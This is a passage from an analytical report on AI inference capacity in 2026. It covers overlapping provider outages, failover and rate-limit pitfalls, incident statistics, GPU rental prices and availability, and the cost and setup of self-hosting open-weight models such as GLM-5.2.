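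The overlap could plausibly be a coincidence. OpenAI's write-ups describe at least four failures in July 2026, including the three above. In the fourth, on 19 July, cloud maintenance reduced capacity in one region from 7:08 to 8:05 a.m., and OpenAI restored service by sending traffic to other regions (OpenAI, 2026). Three of the four began between 6 and 9 a.m. Pacific time. ChatGPT developed a fault in those hours on about one July morning in ten, so a long Claude outage in the same hours would have about a one-in-ten chance of overlapping with one by coincidence. If the four failures had been spread evenly around the clock, that chance would be closer to one in sixty.

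Four incidents are too few to give a precise rate. But both companies have frequent failures, many during busy hours, so some long ones were bound to overlap eventually. The most likely explanation for 3 September is that the Memphis outage took down Grok and part of Claude, and OpenAI made an unrelated mistake the same morning.

### Why failed requests may not reach a rival's chips

Many business requests are not redirected to another service during a short outage. Ticong points out that software built on one company's API switches to another provider automatically only if someone has set this up beforehand. Otherwise, coding tools and automated tasks may stay down until engineers redirect them, and a two-hour outage can end before that happens.

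Automatic switching between providers can fail when customers reach their own rate limits. In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) ran 100 simultaneous conversations through software that switched to a second provider when the first failed. The second provider had a strict limit and refused some requests. The software resent them at fixed intervals, which used up the limit again, so the requests kept being refused and the whole system failed. The fix was to wait longer after each refusal and to vary the wait at random, so that the requests did not all return together.

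This comes closest to showing that one provider's failure can make a second one unavailable, but it doesn't show whether chips were short. The second provider might have had thousands of idle accelerators and kept serving its other customers, even though both providers would appear to be down to the customer.

Pandey and Singh, who work for a company that makes such switching software, mainly studied whether conversations could continue after a switch between models. The new model correctly used a detail from earlier in the conversation in 99.2% of 750 switches when the software passed on the full history, but almost never when it passed on only the latest message. Passing on the full history gives the second provider more uncached text to process.

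### How often capacity is the problem

Providers rarely publish their internal records of failures, but *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), by three Microsoft employees, examines all 156 high-severity incidents on a large Microsoft inference service between April and June 2025. Engineers sorted the incidents by cause, and in a check of 31 of them, the labels agreed about 90% of the time.

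About 60% of the incidents were failures of the inference engine, the software that runs the model on the accelerators. In 29% of those failures, or about 27 incidents (17% of the total), the engine had run out of resources such as memory or GPU time. Late delivery of computing capacity caused perhaps two more incidents. Another 43 or so were timeouts and slow responses, which heavy load can cause. A shortage of capacity was therefore behind somewhere between a sixth and nearly half of all the incidents, depending on how many of the timeouts and slow responses were due to load.

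The study also records which action ended each incident:

| Action | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None, or monitoring only | 75 | 48.1% |
| Change to code or settings | 44 | 28.2% |
| Adding capacity | 15 | 9.6% |
| Restarting or rebalancing machines | 14 | 9.0% |
| Rerouting traffic to healthy machines or regions | 7 | 4.5% |
| Deleting a deployment | 1 | 0.6% |

Rerouting, or failover, ended only seven of the 156 incidents, but this probably understates its value. Ranganathan and colleagues counted each incident under the first action that worked, and a failover that works immediately may prevent a high-severity incident from being recorded. About 96% of the incidents affected a single endpoint, the address at which customers reach a model, so there was often a healthy one to send traffic to. But moving work between machines requires spare GPUs, which Ranganathan and colleagues call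 "the limiting factor" in recovering from failed machines.

Staff made every capacity increase by hand. A quarter of incidents took more than about 32 hours to bring under control in April, and more than about 49 hours in May. These times are much longer than the public outages described above, perhaps because many of the incidents affected few customers.

The results come from one company and exclude minor incidents. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), an earlier study of Microsoft's services, found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents, whereas Ranganathan and colleagues attributed only 20% of incidents to it. Differences in how the two studies define infrastructure may explain part of the gap. The three months that Ranganathan and colleagues studied include ChatGPT's outage of 10 June 2025, but their study has no category for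 a rush of customers from a competitor, so any such rush would be hidden among the timeouts and cases of exhausted resources.

### Outages and longer withdrawals

An outage of a few hours displaces much less demand than a withdrawal lasting months would. On 10 June 2025, a student could put off an essay until the evening, and a company without a backup could wait for OpenAI to repair its servers, but neither would wait months. Within days or weeks, engineers would write the software needed to switch providers, and work that an outage only delays would move to another provider permanently. Claude and DeepSeek apparently coped that day, but this is weak evidence that they could absorb ChatGPT's users for months.

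However, more chips would be available during a long withdrawal than during an outage. In an outage, the operator keeps its working chips ready for the model's return, and rivals have no time to obtain more. Over several months, the operator can run another model on the freed chips, and rivals can rent capacity. Anthropic could use its first chips from Colossus 1 about ten weeks after its surge of users began in February, which would be far too late for any outage but in time for much of a six-month withdrawal.

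Outages are a better guide to the first day of a withdrawal. The 30 July outage began at 6:20 a.m. California time, and OpenAI took more than an hour to start adding capacity for its existing customers. If a rival had lost its main model at 7 a.m. that day, users who switched to ChatGPT would have found part of it already at capacity.

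## Renting more chips in the 2026 market

When OpenAI ran short of capacity on 30 July 2026, its engineers restored service with machines the company already had. A provider with no spare machines can rent chips already running in a data centre, which is much faster than buying new ones. Anthropic rented chips this way in May, when demand was growing too fast for peak-hour limits to contain, as Alderson (2026) argues in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*.

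Whether another provider could rent more chips after a withdrawal would depend on the rental market that month. In spring 2026 almost nothing was available. In late November several reports described a surplus, although hourly rents for Nvidia's newer chips were still well above their late-summer levels.

### Who rents chips, and for how long

GPUs can be rented from large cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, or from neoclouds, smaller firms such as CoreWeave and Lambda whose main business is renting them out. In 2026 they mostly offered two generations of Nvidia chips, the older Hopper (H100 and H200) and the newer Blackwell (B200 and B300). SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps AI companies find GPUs, divides the market by contract length in *The Great GPU Shortage*.

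Short-term rentals last less than three months. On-demand customers pay by the hour and keep the machine for as long as they like. Sean (2026) explains in *Spot Instances* that spot capacity is spare capacity that a cloud company sells cheaply and can take back at short notice. Spot chips are poorly suited to serving displaced demand, because the company is most likely to reclaim them when demand from other customers is high.

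AI start-ups, smaller laboratories and other companies rent chips on contracts of three months to three years. Buyer and seller negotiate the price privately, often with a prepayment of about a quarter. One-year contracts react fastest to a shortage because the big AI laboratories come to this part of the market when their own supply runs short.

AI laboratories get most of their rented chips through four- or five-year deals. A single deal typically covers 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for about 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Neoclouds like these contracts because they can borrow against them to build the cluster. By spring 2026, the laboratories had reserved most of the large clusters that were starting up.

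This gives the largest providers an advantage after a withdrawal. A laboratory that ordered a cluster for next month's growth can use it to serve a rival's customers instead, while a smaller host has to look for chips among those the laboratories haven't taken.

### Flat prices in a sold-out market

On-demand sellers usually set an hourly price and leave it unchanged for long periods. They watch what share of their fleet is in use, cut the price if too many chips are idle, and raise it if the fleet is full and they expect it to stay full. A full fleet can therefore have the same list price as a half-empty one. SemiAnalysis considers utilisation a better guide than price to demand in this market, but sellers rarely publish utilisation figures.

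The H100's price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows how misleading a price can be. The table's ranges, in dollars per GPU-hour, cover the middle half of the prices SemiAnalysis surveyed.

| Month | On-demand | One-year contract | Midpoint of one-year range | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 | 1.70 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 | 1.78 | 2.82 |
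| February 2026 | Sold out | 1.80–2.35 | 2.08 | 2.83 |
| March 2026 | Sold out | 2.00–2.70 | 2.35 | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | Sold out | 2.10–2.70 | 2.40 | – |

The one-year price rose by 38% between October and March, while the composite index, which combines prices from across the market, fell slightly. The index gives the large clouds the most weight, and when a source misses an hour, it carries forward that source's last price for a limited time. These choices are sensible for a financial benchmark, which should be stable, but a provider could not have used the index to tell whether it could get 1,000 GPUs by Friday.

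Advertised and actual prices can also differ. In mid-October 2026, completed H100 rentals at neoclouds averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two samples covered different sellers and dates, so the gap may not be due only to discounts.

### The shortage of spring 2026

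SemiAnalysis tested availability more directly by trying to rent 64 H100s or H200s, which is eight servers. Half the providers it asked had none, and most had no Hopper chips coming off contract. For comparison, DeepSeek used 144 GPUs for the decode phase of a single copy of its model in 2025.

Some of the largest neoclouds had stopped renting out single servers, and customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for spot B200s at Amazon, even though spot rentals are supposed to be the cheap option. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due to come online until August or September.

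SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage to coding agents, image and video generation, and the spread of open-weight models. Supply was also slow to grow. Memory chips cost four to five times as much as a year earlier, and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of parts, so some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters.

Customers who already had chips then made the shortage worse by keeping them. On-demand customers held on to their machines even after prices rose, and AI laboratories renewed their contracts for old H100 clusters, so those chips did not return to the market. Customers would have the same reason to keep their machines in the days after a major withdrawal, when replacements would be hardest to find.

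The government's order against Claude Fable 5 came during this shortage. If it had shut down all of Anthropic, Anthropic's rivals would have had to look for hardware in a market with almost no uncommitted capacity before August.

Even so, two of the year's largest rentals date from these months. 虎嗅's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026) reports that Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX in May, and that Google signed a contract with SpaceX on 5 June for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs. Apparently, a very large block of chips can still be available in a sold-out market if one owner has built more than it can use. But there may be only one such owner, and the first company to sign gets the chips.

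### Reports of a surplus in November

On 30 November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". According to a summary in *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30% to 40% in a few weeks. The chief executive of Featherless AI, which rents GPUs, had obtained B200s and B300s for three to five years at 20% below October's average rent.

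财联社 attributes the fall to a short-term surplus of chips in America, caused by a new US export rule, and to lower demand from AI companies, caused by higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres. The delays leave more servers unsold, but a provider that needs capacity quickly would also find fewer chips with the power and cooling to answer requests.

SemiAnalysis told its clients on 24 November that rents were cooling. *AI*, a newsletter post on the chip rental market (Parekh, 2026), reports that its first example was SpaceX, which had cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 an hour per GPU to $10–12. The lower price was about what SpaceX's largest customers were already paying. Google's contract roughly supports this, since $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs is about $11.50 an hour each.

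Nvidia said in its November earnings call that customers were renewing multi-year Hopper contracts at twice the original price, B300 rents had risen more than 60% since the chip's launch, and cloud providers were at full capacity, according to DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026). Ornn and Silicon Data, two firms that track chip rents, told TechCrunch that they also saw no lasting fall in demand, according to Сизов's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026).

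These accounts measure different things:

| Measure | What it covers | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Ornn, B200 | Completed hourly rentals | Up 40% in three months, to $8.92 |
| SemiAnalysis, B200 | Prices across the market, with most weight on large clouds | Up 20% in three months, to $6.62 |
| Nvidia, B300 | Rents since the chip's launch | Up more than 60% |
| SpaceX, Blackwell | Asking price for small clusters | Down 20–35% |
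| Featherless AI, B200 and B300 | One company's three- to five-year contracts | 20% below October's average |
| The Information, some advanced chips | Multi-year contracts | Down 30–40% in a few weeks |

Different dates explain part of the conflict. Ornn's B200 price was $6.38 in early September and peaked at nearly $10 on 8 November. It fell to $9.07 about two weeks later, according to SpaceX资讯 (2026) in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, and was $8.92 in early December. Rents were therefore well above their late-summer level and about 10% below their peak. Nvidia's figure for Hopper renewals has an even earlier baseline, contracts that customers presumably signed years ago, so it could be true even if rents had dropped sharply since October.

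Ornn told TechCrunch that the fall was a single dip after the export rule took effect. Its own figures show that rental prices for other chips fell more, by 16% for the H200 between 11 and about 23 November and by 24% for the B300 since mid-October. The B300's decline began before the November rule, so the rule can't fully explain it. But prices rise and fall sharply from week to week. In the week to 28 November, the H200 rose 14.7% and the B200 rose 4.7%, while the B300 fell 5.7%, as measured in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

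Contract length probably explains most of the rest. Someone who rents a chip for four years cares about what it will be worth in 2028, and buyers expected many new chips by then. According to Parekh, JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. Multi-year rents can therefore fall steeply while short-term rentals remain expensive, so a cheaper four-year contract is weak evidence that any chips are idle now.

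Rental prices also vary with cluster size. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, confirmed that prices had fallen for deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer, but said that tightly connected clusters had become more expensive and that SpaceX's average rent was rising. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) reports that in early December Gavin Baker, an early investor in Nvidia, said companies wanting 1,024 GPUs or more couldn't find enough even at prices above November's. Both statements cover a cluster of 2,000 GPUs, so they are consistent only if the price of such a cluster depends mainly on whether it has fast links between servers.

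Nearly everyone quoted has money at stake. Musk rents out chips, and Nvidia sells them and has promised up to $118 billion in guarantees to support its cloud customers, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026). Completed rentals are the most trustworthy evidence, and they suggest that chips had become a little easier to rent since early November but were still hard to get for immediate use. The 30–40% fall is the hardest figure to reconcile with the others. It may well be right for some contracts, but Featherless got a smaller discount.

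Subletting of rented servers is also growing. In early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to pass on servers they had rented. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) describes one seller as a well-known company with revenue of tens of millions of dollars a month, and says the servers stand idle between training runs. SemiAnalysis also heard of renters subletting their clusters during the spring shortage, so subletting alone doesn't show a surplus. These servers are already installed and running, so they are more useful in an emergency than servers still in boxes, but the start-ups will probably want them back for their next training runs.

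### The 50,000 H200s

The largest identifiable block of chips in the November reports was a cluster of about 50,000 H200s that Anthropic rents from SpaceX. It has more than 20 times as many GPUs as DeepSeek used for its public service in early 2025. SemiAnalysis told its clients that Anthropic would not renew the lease and that SpaceX was offering the cluster to others at about $5 per GPU per hour. Renting the whole cluster at that price would cost $6 million a day.

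These chips were very probably still Anthropic's in November, although several headlines described them as already returned. SpaceX was offering delivery in early 2027. The first firm periods of Anthropic's SpaceX agreements run until January and March 2027, and after that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to the share prospectus terms reported in 字母榜's *Anthropic要跑？* (2026). A rival that lost a model in December could not have started using the chips that month unless Anthropic agreed to give them up early.

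IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) reports only that Anthropic "may" not renew. Musk said Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting from SpaceX and wanted much more capacity. Both could be true if Anthropic is replacing old chips with new ones. It doesn't seem to need fewer chips, since its payments to SpaceX were due to rise from $1.25 billion a month under the original agreements to $3.1 billion a month in December.

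The $5 price is 23% below the $6.53 that H200s were renting for on Ornn's index. The comparison is a little unfair, because the $5 price is for a huge block next year and the index price is for hours available now. Still, SpaceX evidently didn't expect to rent out these chips at today's price in 2027.

The contracts would matter most if Anthropic stopped operating. At $12 an hour, the top of SpaceX's new range, $3.1 billion a month pays for about 350,000 GPUs, and for more if many of them are older chips. These GPUs would all become idle, in buildings with power, just as Anthropic's customers were looking for another service. SpaceX could rent them to OpenAI or Google, which would considerably reduce the harm from losing Anthropic. But SpaceX would first have to end or renegotiate the leases still in force, and the new tenant would have to install its own software. If Anthropic had failed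 financially, a court or regulator might also need to approve the transfer.

### Idle chips and usable chips

An idle GPU may not help a provider with a queue of users, and one reason is its location. The export rule stops Chinese companies from using advanced chips through data centres in Southeast Asia, and the head of General Compute, a neocloud, told TechCrunch that perhaps one gigawatt of capacity would return to the market. By SemiAnalysis's ratio, that would be 480,000 chips if all of them were GB300s, though the real mix is surely different.

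American customers could use them despite the distance. Sending a request from New York to Singapore and back adds about a quarter of a second, which few people would notice in a ten-second answer. But contracts or national laws forbid many companies to send data abroad. EconoTimes reports that Nvidia has also asked its manufacturing partners to hold back server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Those servers could go to America instead, but they would still need a building and electricity there.

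Networking is a smaller obstacle for serving than for training. SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of delays on the links and mismatched chips, according to Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. 虎嗅 adds that the mixture of chip types at the site had made it hard to train Grok there. The site was still valuable to Anthropic. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work in step, whereas a service runs many separate copies of a model, each on one to a few dozen servers. These copies exchange little data with one another.

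The small clusters that became cheaper in November therefore suit displaced demand fairly well. A provider could rent 1,000 GPUs in each of ten places and spread its users among them. It would lose some efficiency because the largest mixture-of-experts models run best on systems such as Nvidia's GB300 racks, which join 72 chips with very fast links.

Memory seems to affect the price more than arithmetic speed does. In late November an H200 rented for $6.88 an hour and an H100 for $2.95. The two chips have the same processor, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. A large model and its users' conversations may fit on one server of eight H200s but need two or more servers of H100s. Thin trading could have distorted either price, but a gap that wide suggests that the cheaper H100s would be a poor substitute for the chips inference providers want.

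Software can also keep a provider from using the available chips. Google's TPUs need different low-level code from Nvidia's GPUs, and a model may run badly at first on an unfamiliar chip, as DeepSeek's V4 did in April. Long contracts often supply machines with no serving software, which suits a large laboratory with its own engineers but would slow down almost anyone else.

A company with a closed model also has to worry that whoever rents out the servers could copy its parameters. Anthropic or OpenAI would probably refuse to load its best model onto servers sublet by an unknown start-up, however cheap they were. A company that serves open-weight models doesn't need to keep the parameters secret, so it could use those servers the same day if its customers' privacy rules allowed it.

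### From order to first request

The times in the table are measured from launch, announcement or order, depending on which date is available for each case. They don't include finding a supplier and negotiating with it, which can take longer than delivery.

| Source of chips | Example | Time until useful |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand servers, if any are free | Small-cluster tests by Xu and colleagues | 11 to 18 minutes |
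| A running data centre | Anthropic at Colossus 1, May 2026 | A few days for the first chips, about a month for all |
| A large block delivered in stages | Google's June contract with SpaceX | Up to four months for the full amount |
| A new Blackwell cluster | Quotes to SemiAnalysis in spring 2026 | Two to four months |
| New capacity nobody had booked | The market in spring 2026 | At least four or five months |
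| A cluster between tenants | The 50,000 H200s | One to four months |

The four-month figure for Google comes from its payment schedule. Google pays a reduced fee until October and the full $920 million a month from then on, so some of the chips must have arrived earlier. Kowalski (2026) adds in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* that Google too can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027. With a notice period of that length, a provider would need at least roughly 90 days to move chips from one customer to another without the first customer's consent.

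Providers that buy new chips still have to queue, because Nvidia decides how many each cloud customer gets. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, closely watches these allocations. The bank Nomura expects 20% to 40% of Nvidia's 72-chip racks to go to SpaceX in 2027, according to 字母榜. More providers may then have to rent from SpaceX in an emergency, and a failure at SpaceX would affect them too, as one probably affected Claude and Grok on 3 September.

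In spring 2026, an overloaded provider could have rented very few chips in less than two months, unless it had a lucky find like Colossus 1. In late November, it could probably have found some small clusters within days or weeks, and tens of thousands of chips by early 2027. It could not have rented a large block of chips on the first day in either period.

### Whether renting would be worth it

A provider taking in a rival's users doesn't know how long they will stay. Fable was gone for less than 19 days. A provider that had signed a one-year H100 contract at $2.35 an hour to serve Fable's users, and had no use for the chips afterwards, would have paid about $45 for each hour it needed. On-demand rental avoids the long commitment, but on-demand capacity sells out first.

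Renting more chips looks much better for a growing provider, because it can use them for its own future customers. Anthropic could rent Colossus 1 without worrying about whether the people who had left ChatGPT in March would stay. Being able to sublet the chips also helps, especially when rents are rising.

By late 2026 these reasons to rent had weakened. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) shows that chip rents rose over the year while token prices plunged. According to Parekh, since late August B200 rents had risen 48% and Anthropic's token prices had fallen 49%. If a GPU still produced the same number of tokens an hour, each dollar of rent would bring in about a third of the revenue it had in August. Better software will have offset some of that drop. But at those prices a provider would still have good reason to rent chips only for the customers who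 pay most, and to let the others wait.

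## Running an open-weight model on one's own hardware

A company that loses a hosted model can also download an open-weight model and run it on accelerators it owns or rents (self-hosting). No provider can then switch the model off. But a company without suitable chips has to find them in the rental market at the same time as the other companies that lost the model.

If a closed model is withdrawn, a software company whose programmers and customer-service tools depended on it has to choose an open-weight replacement, work out how much memory the new model needs, get the machines, install serving software, test the model on its own work, and move its traffic.

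### Choosing a model and fitting it in memory

One strong candidate in late 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Willison reports that in October it scored 55 on an index of AI model test results compiled by Artificial Analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon scored 53. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and its own licence. A company that wanted to run it would need its lawyers to read the terms first. GLM-5.2, the Zhipu model that came out while Fable was withdrawn, is older but only about a quarter of the size, and its standard MIT licence allows almost any use.

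A model's size in memory depends on its precision, the number of bits it uses for each parameter. The table's minimum memory figures for GLM-5.2 come from vLLM's *GLM-5.2* (2026) and include about a fifth more memory than the parameters occupy. The Kimi figure covers only the parameters.

| Model | Precision | Memory | Smallest H200 or B200 installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16-bit | 1,786 GB | Two servers of eight H200s |
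| GLM-5.2 | 8-bit | 893 GB | One server of eight H200s |
| GLM-5.2 | 4-bit | 558 GB | Four B200s, going by memory alone |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4-bit | 1,400 GB | Two servers of eight H200s |

The last row is based on the assumption that K3.1 Pro needs the same machines as Kimi K3, an earlier model of the same size. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends two H200 servers for that model, and Lambda also runs it on 16 GPUs in two servers, with a fast link between them. 问舟's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026) points out that a model anyone can download may still be far too big for most people to run. At 16 bits per parameter, K3.1 Pro takes up 5.6 terabytes.

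The company therefore picks GLM-5.2 at 8-bit precision. It would need two servers of eight H100s each, because one has only 640 GB of memory. The newer edition of vLLM's *GLM-5.2* also allows for a smaller setup, with four of AMD's MI355X chips running a 4-bit version of the model.

A server that can hold the model may still serve very few users, because conversations need memory too. In *Serving GLM-5.2 for Agentic Workloads on llm-d*, Ayoub, Fama and colleagues tested GLM-5.2 with traffic based on 219 real Claude Code sessions, in which the median request from a main agent had 195,000 tokens of input. The simplest setup, on one server of eight H200s, keeps a copy of every conversation's cache on all eight GPUs. This leaves room for 598,000 tokens, or three conversations of that size. Spreading the model over two linked servers removes the duplication and leaves room for about 5.2 million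 tokens per server, or 26 such conversations.

### Installing, testing and moving traffic

Software is rarely the slow step. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gave instructions for running K3 on the day of its release. GLM-5.2 is about 744 GB at 8 bits, which takes ten minutes to download at 10 gigabits a second and more than an hour and a half at 1 gigabit. A single command then starts the server. Xu and colleagues' cluster took 17 and a half minutes to start serving GLM-5.2, so an engineer with a suitable machine could probably have it answering requests the same afternoon. Getting it to perform well takes longer, as happened with DeepSeek's V4 in its first weeks.

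The company should then test the model on its own tasks, at the precision it plans to use. Baseten, which hosts models for other companies, converted GLM-5.2 from 8 bits to 4 and got roughly equal scores on a benchmark of function calling, where a model has to operate other software. This is encouraging for coding agents but is weak evidence about tasks such as drafting contracts. Tests also catch mistakes in the setup. Ayoub and colleagues found that requests to use tools failed if engineers switched on the relevant option on the decode servers but not on the prefill servers.

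Moving the traffic can take only a change of address and a few other settings, as in Lambda's instructions for pointing Claude Code at a self-hosted copy of GLM-5.2. Moving a small share of users first would be wise, because conversations started on the old model have no cache on the new one. In one of Ayoub and colleagues' tests, the median wait for a first token was 7.5 seconds on opening turns with nothing cached and 2.7 seconds on later turns, even though the later prompts were up to four times longer.

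### The cost of ten billion tokens a day

Suppose the company uses 10 billion tokens a day, about a twentieth of what Fable handled on OpenRouter. At the medians in the Claude Code data, with 107 requests per session, that would cover only about 480 sessions a day. The mean load would be 116,000 tokens a second (10 billion / 86,400), and a peak of three times the mean would be 347,000.

To turn this into a number of GPUs, divide the peak by the measured throughput per GPU, and then by 0.85 and 0.95. The first allowance is the utilisation cap that Chen and colleagues use in their planning, and the second is their rule of thumb for machines under repair. The result depends enormously on which measurement the company uses:

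| | Coding agents, mostly cached | Single-turn chat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5 |
| Measured throughput per H200 | 6,839 tokens/s | 572 tokens/s |
| H200s needed, in servers of eight | 64 | 752 |
| Monthly rent at $2.71 per GPU-hour | $127,000 | $1.49 million |
| Monthly rent at $6.88 per GPU-hour | $321,000 | $3.78 million |

Ayoub and colleagues measured the first throughput on 64 H200s and assumed the lower rent. The higher rent is what H200s were renting for in late November. The second throughput comes from SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on H200*, which tested GLM-5.2's predecessor with 8,000-token prompts, 1,000-token answers, and 50 tokens a second for each user.

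Caching probably explains most of the twelvefold gap. In the coding test, 98.6% of the tokens were input, mostly from the cache, and cached tokens count fully toward the throughput figure. On the first morning after a withdrawal, the cache would be nearly empty, and the company might need far more than 64 GPUs for a while. A cache that is too small also slows the service. When Ayoub and colleagues restricted the GPU cache and didn't keep a copy in ordinary memory, throughput fell by 78% and users waited about a minute for their first token.

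The 64-GPU cluster has three groups of 16 GPUs for prefill but only one for decode, so the failure of a single server in the decode group could stop every answer. A second decode group would bring the cluster to 80 GPUs and the monthly rent to $158,000 at the lower price.

Newer chips reduce the number of GPUs needed, but by how much depends on tuning. Lambda got up to 7,270 tokens a second from a server of eight B200s handling 32 requests at once, or about 900 per GPU. At that rate, the company would need 60 such servers to meet peak demand. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on B200* reports up to 4,134 tokens a second per GPU on GLM-5, in tests that included 4-bit precision and more elaborate multi-server setups. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5.2 on MI355X* reports up to 11,956 for coding agents. A company following a basic guide in an emergency should expect results closer to Lambda's.

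Ayoub and colleagues conclude that renting GPUs for GLM-5.2 costs a fraction of what API providers charge per token. They acknowledge that this assumes the cluster runs at the measured load day and night. The example company's average load is only 26% of the cluster's measured capacity, because it has to size the cluster for peak load. It pays about $0.42 in rent per million tokens. At Zhipu's own API prices, the same coding traffic would cost about $0.37 per million tokens, or $114,000 a month, if 95% of the input came from the cache. Self-hosting therefore saves nothing here, even before the cost of engineers and storage. For the chat workload, the API would cost about $530,000 a month, roughly a third of the rent at the lower price.

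### Meta's mixed fleet

A company can combine its own hardware with other sources of capacity. *CAP-AND-TRACK* (Novotny, Szeto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that analyses social media posts and live videos and handles more than 300 million requests a day. It sends some requests to capacity reserved with an outside provider, some to an on-demand pool, and others to Meta's own fleets of accelerators. Together these fleets, including one in outside data centres, had more than 4,000 accelerators at their peaks.

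Meta has a quota for the on-demand pool, which caps its usage but doesn't reserve any hardware. On three consecutive mornings, the pool completed only 1.6% to 3.3% of its usual number of requests, although the quota hadn't changed. The backlog grew to between 8 and 11.5 hours of normal work. Capacity returned each afternoon, and the system cleared the queue in two to three hours. Meta eventually moved this work to a "higher tier" that refuses fewer requests.

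After a large withdrawal, a customer with an on-demand quota as its backup could have the same experience for much longer. Three mornings at one company show that a quota may provide almost no capacity at a busy hour, but not how often this happens.

Meta can't see how full a provider's pool is, so it infers this from refused requests. Every 15 seconds, the software checks what share of recent requests the pool has refused. If the share is 2% or less, it sends requests 3% faster. If the share is higher, it slows down by 1%, or by 15% or 50% once more than half of the requests are refused. This keeps the rate just above what the pool can accept, and refused requests return to the queue.

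A rate limit can also cause refusals. On one of Meta's fleets, an internal quota was rejecting requests while the chips were busy 78–89% of the time and had almost no requests waiting.

Refusing requests early also protects a self-hosted server. Novotny and colleagues sent a test server about twice the load it could carry. When the server accepted every request, the GPU stayed busy, but the number of requests it completed in time fell to zero because it was processing requests whose senders had already given up. When the server capped how many requests it accepted, it kept completing them at nearly its full rate. A company that redirects all its traffic to a new, undersized fleet could easily cause the first outcome.

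Adding machines takes time even for Meta. A new copy of a model takes a little over two minutes to load. In two cases where engineers enlarged a fleet with GPUs already allotted to them, the extra capacity took 13 and 27 minutes to come into service, not counting colleagues' review of the change. Demand can rise faster than that. In the hour when its demand rose most, one workload would have needed at least 74 more H100s than in the hour before, but its whole fleet had at most 45.

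### Work that can wait

Meta can run such a small fleet because no user is waiting for the answers. Over three months, the workload needed 25 H100s on average, but processing every request on arrival would have taken at least 99 in the busiest hour. Meta queues the requests, sends the most urgent first, and sizes the fleet so that the rest finish within a target time. The table shows how often it met its targets over an ordinary month and at the end of a four-day surge in requests, when engineers had added a huge batch of older posts.

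| Priority | Target | Met over a month | Met in the last three days of the rush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 30 minutes | 96% | 99% |
| High | 3 hours | 94% | 89% |
| Middle | 12 hours | 69% | 44% |
| Low | 24 hours | 83% | 55% |

The queue kept urgent work on time during the rush by greatly delaying lower-priority work. That work never gains priority as it waits, so some of it might not run at all in a shortage lasting weeks.

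Many office tasks could wait in the same way, such as summarising yesterday's calls, tagging a document archive or translating a product catalogue. A customer on a support chat can't wait, and neither can a bank deciding whether to block a payment. Coding agents have to respond quickly when a programmer is watching, but not when they check for bugs overnight. Novotny and colleagues have not tried their system on chat or coding agents.

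Suppose half of the tokens in the chat example above are for work that can wait until night, and both halves arrive in the same daily pattern. The urgent half then peaks at 1.5 times the total mean load. A fleet sized for that peak has enough spare capacity to finish the other half overnight, so the company needs 47 servers instead of 94.

### How busy company-owned chips are

If companies already owned many idle accelerators, they could meet some of the displaced demand themselves without renting anything. There are no good public figures for how many accelerators ordinary companies own or how busy they are. Meta is not a typical company, but its records show how hard it is to tell whether a chip is idle.

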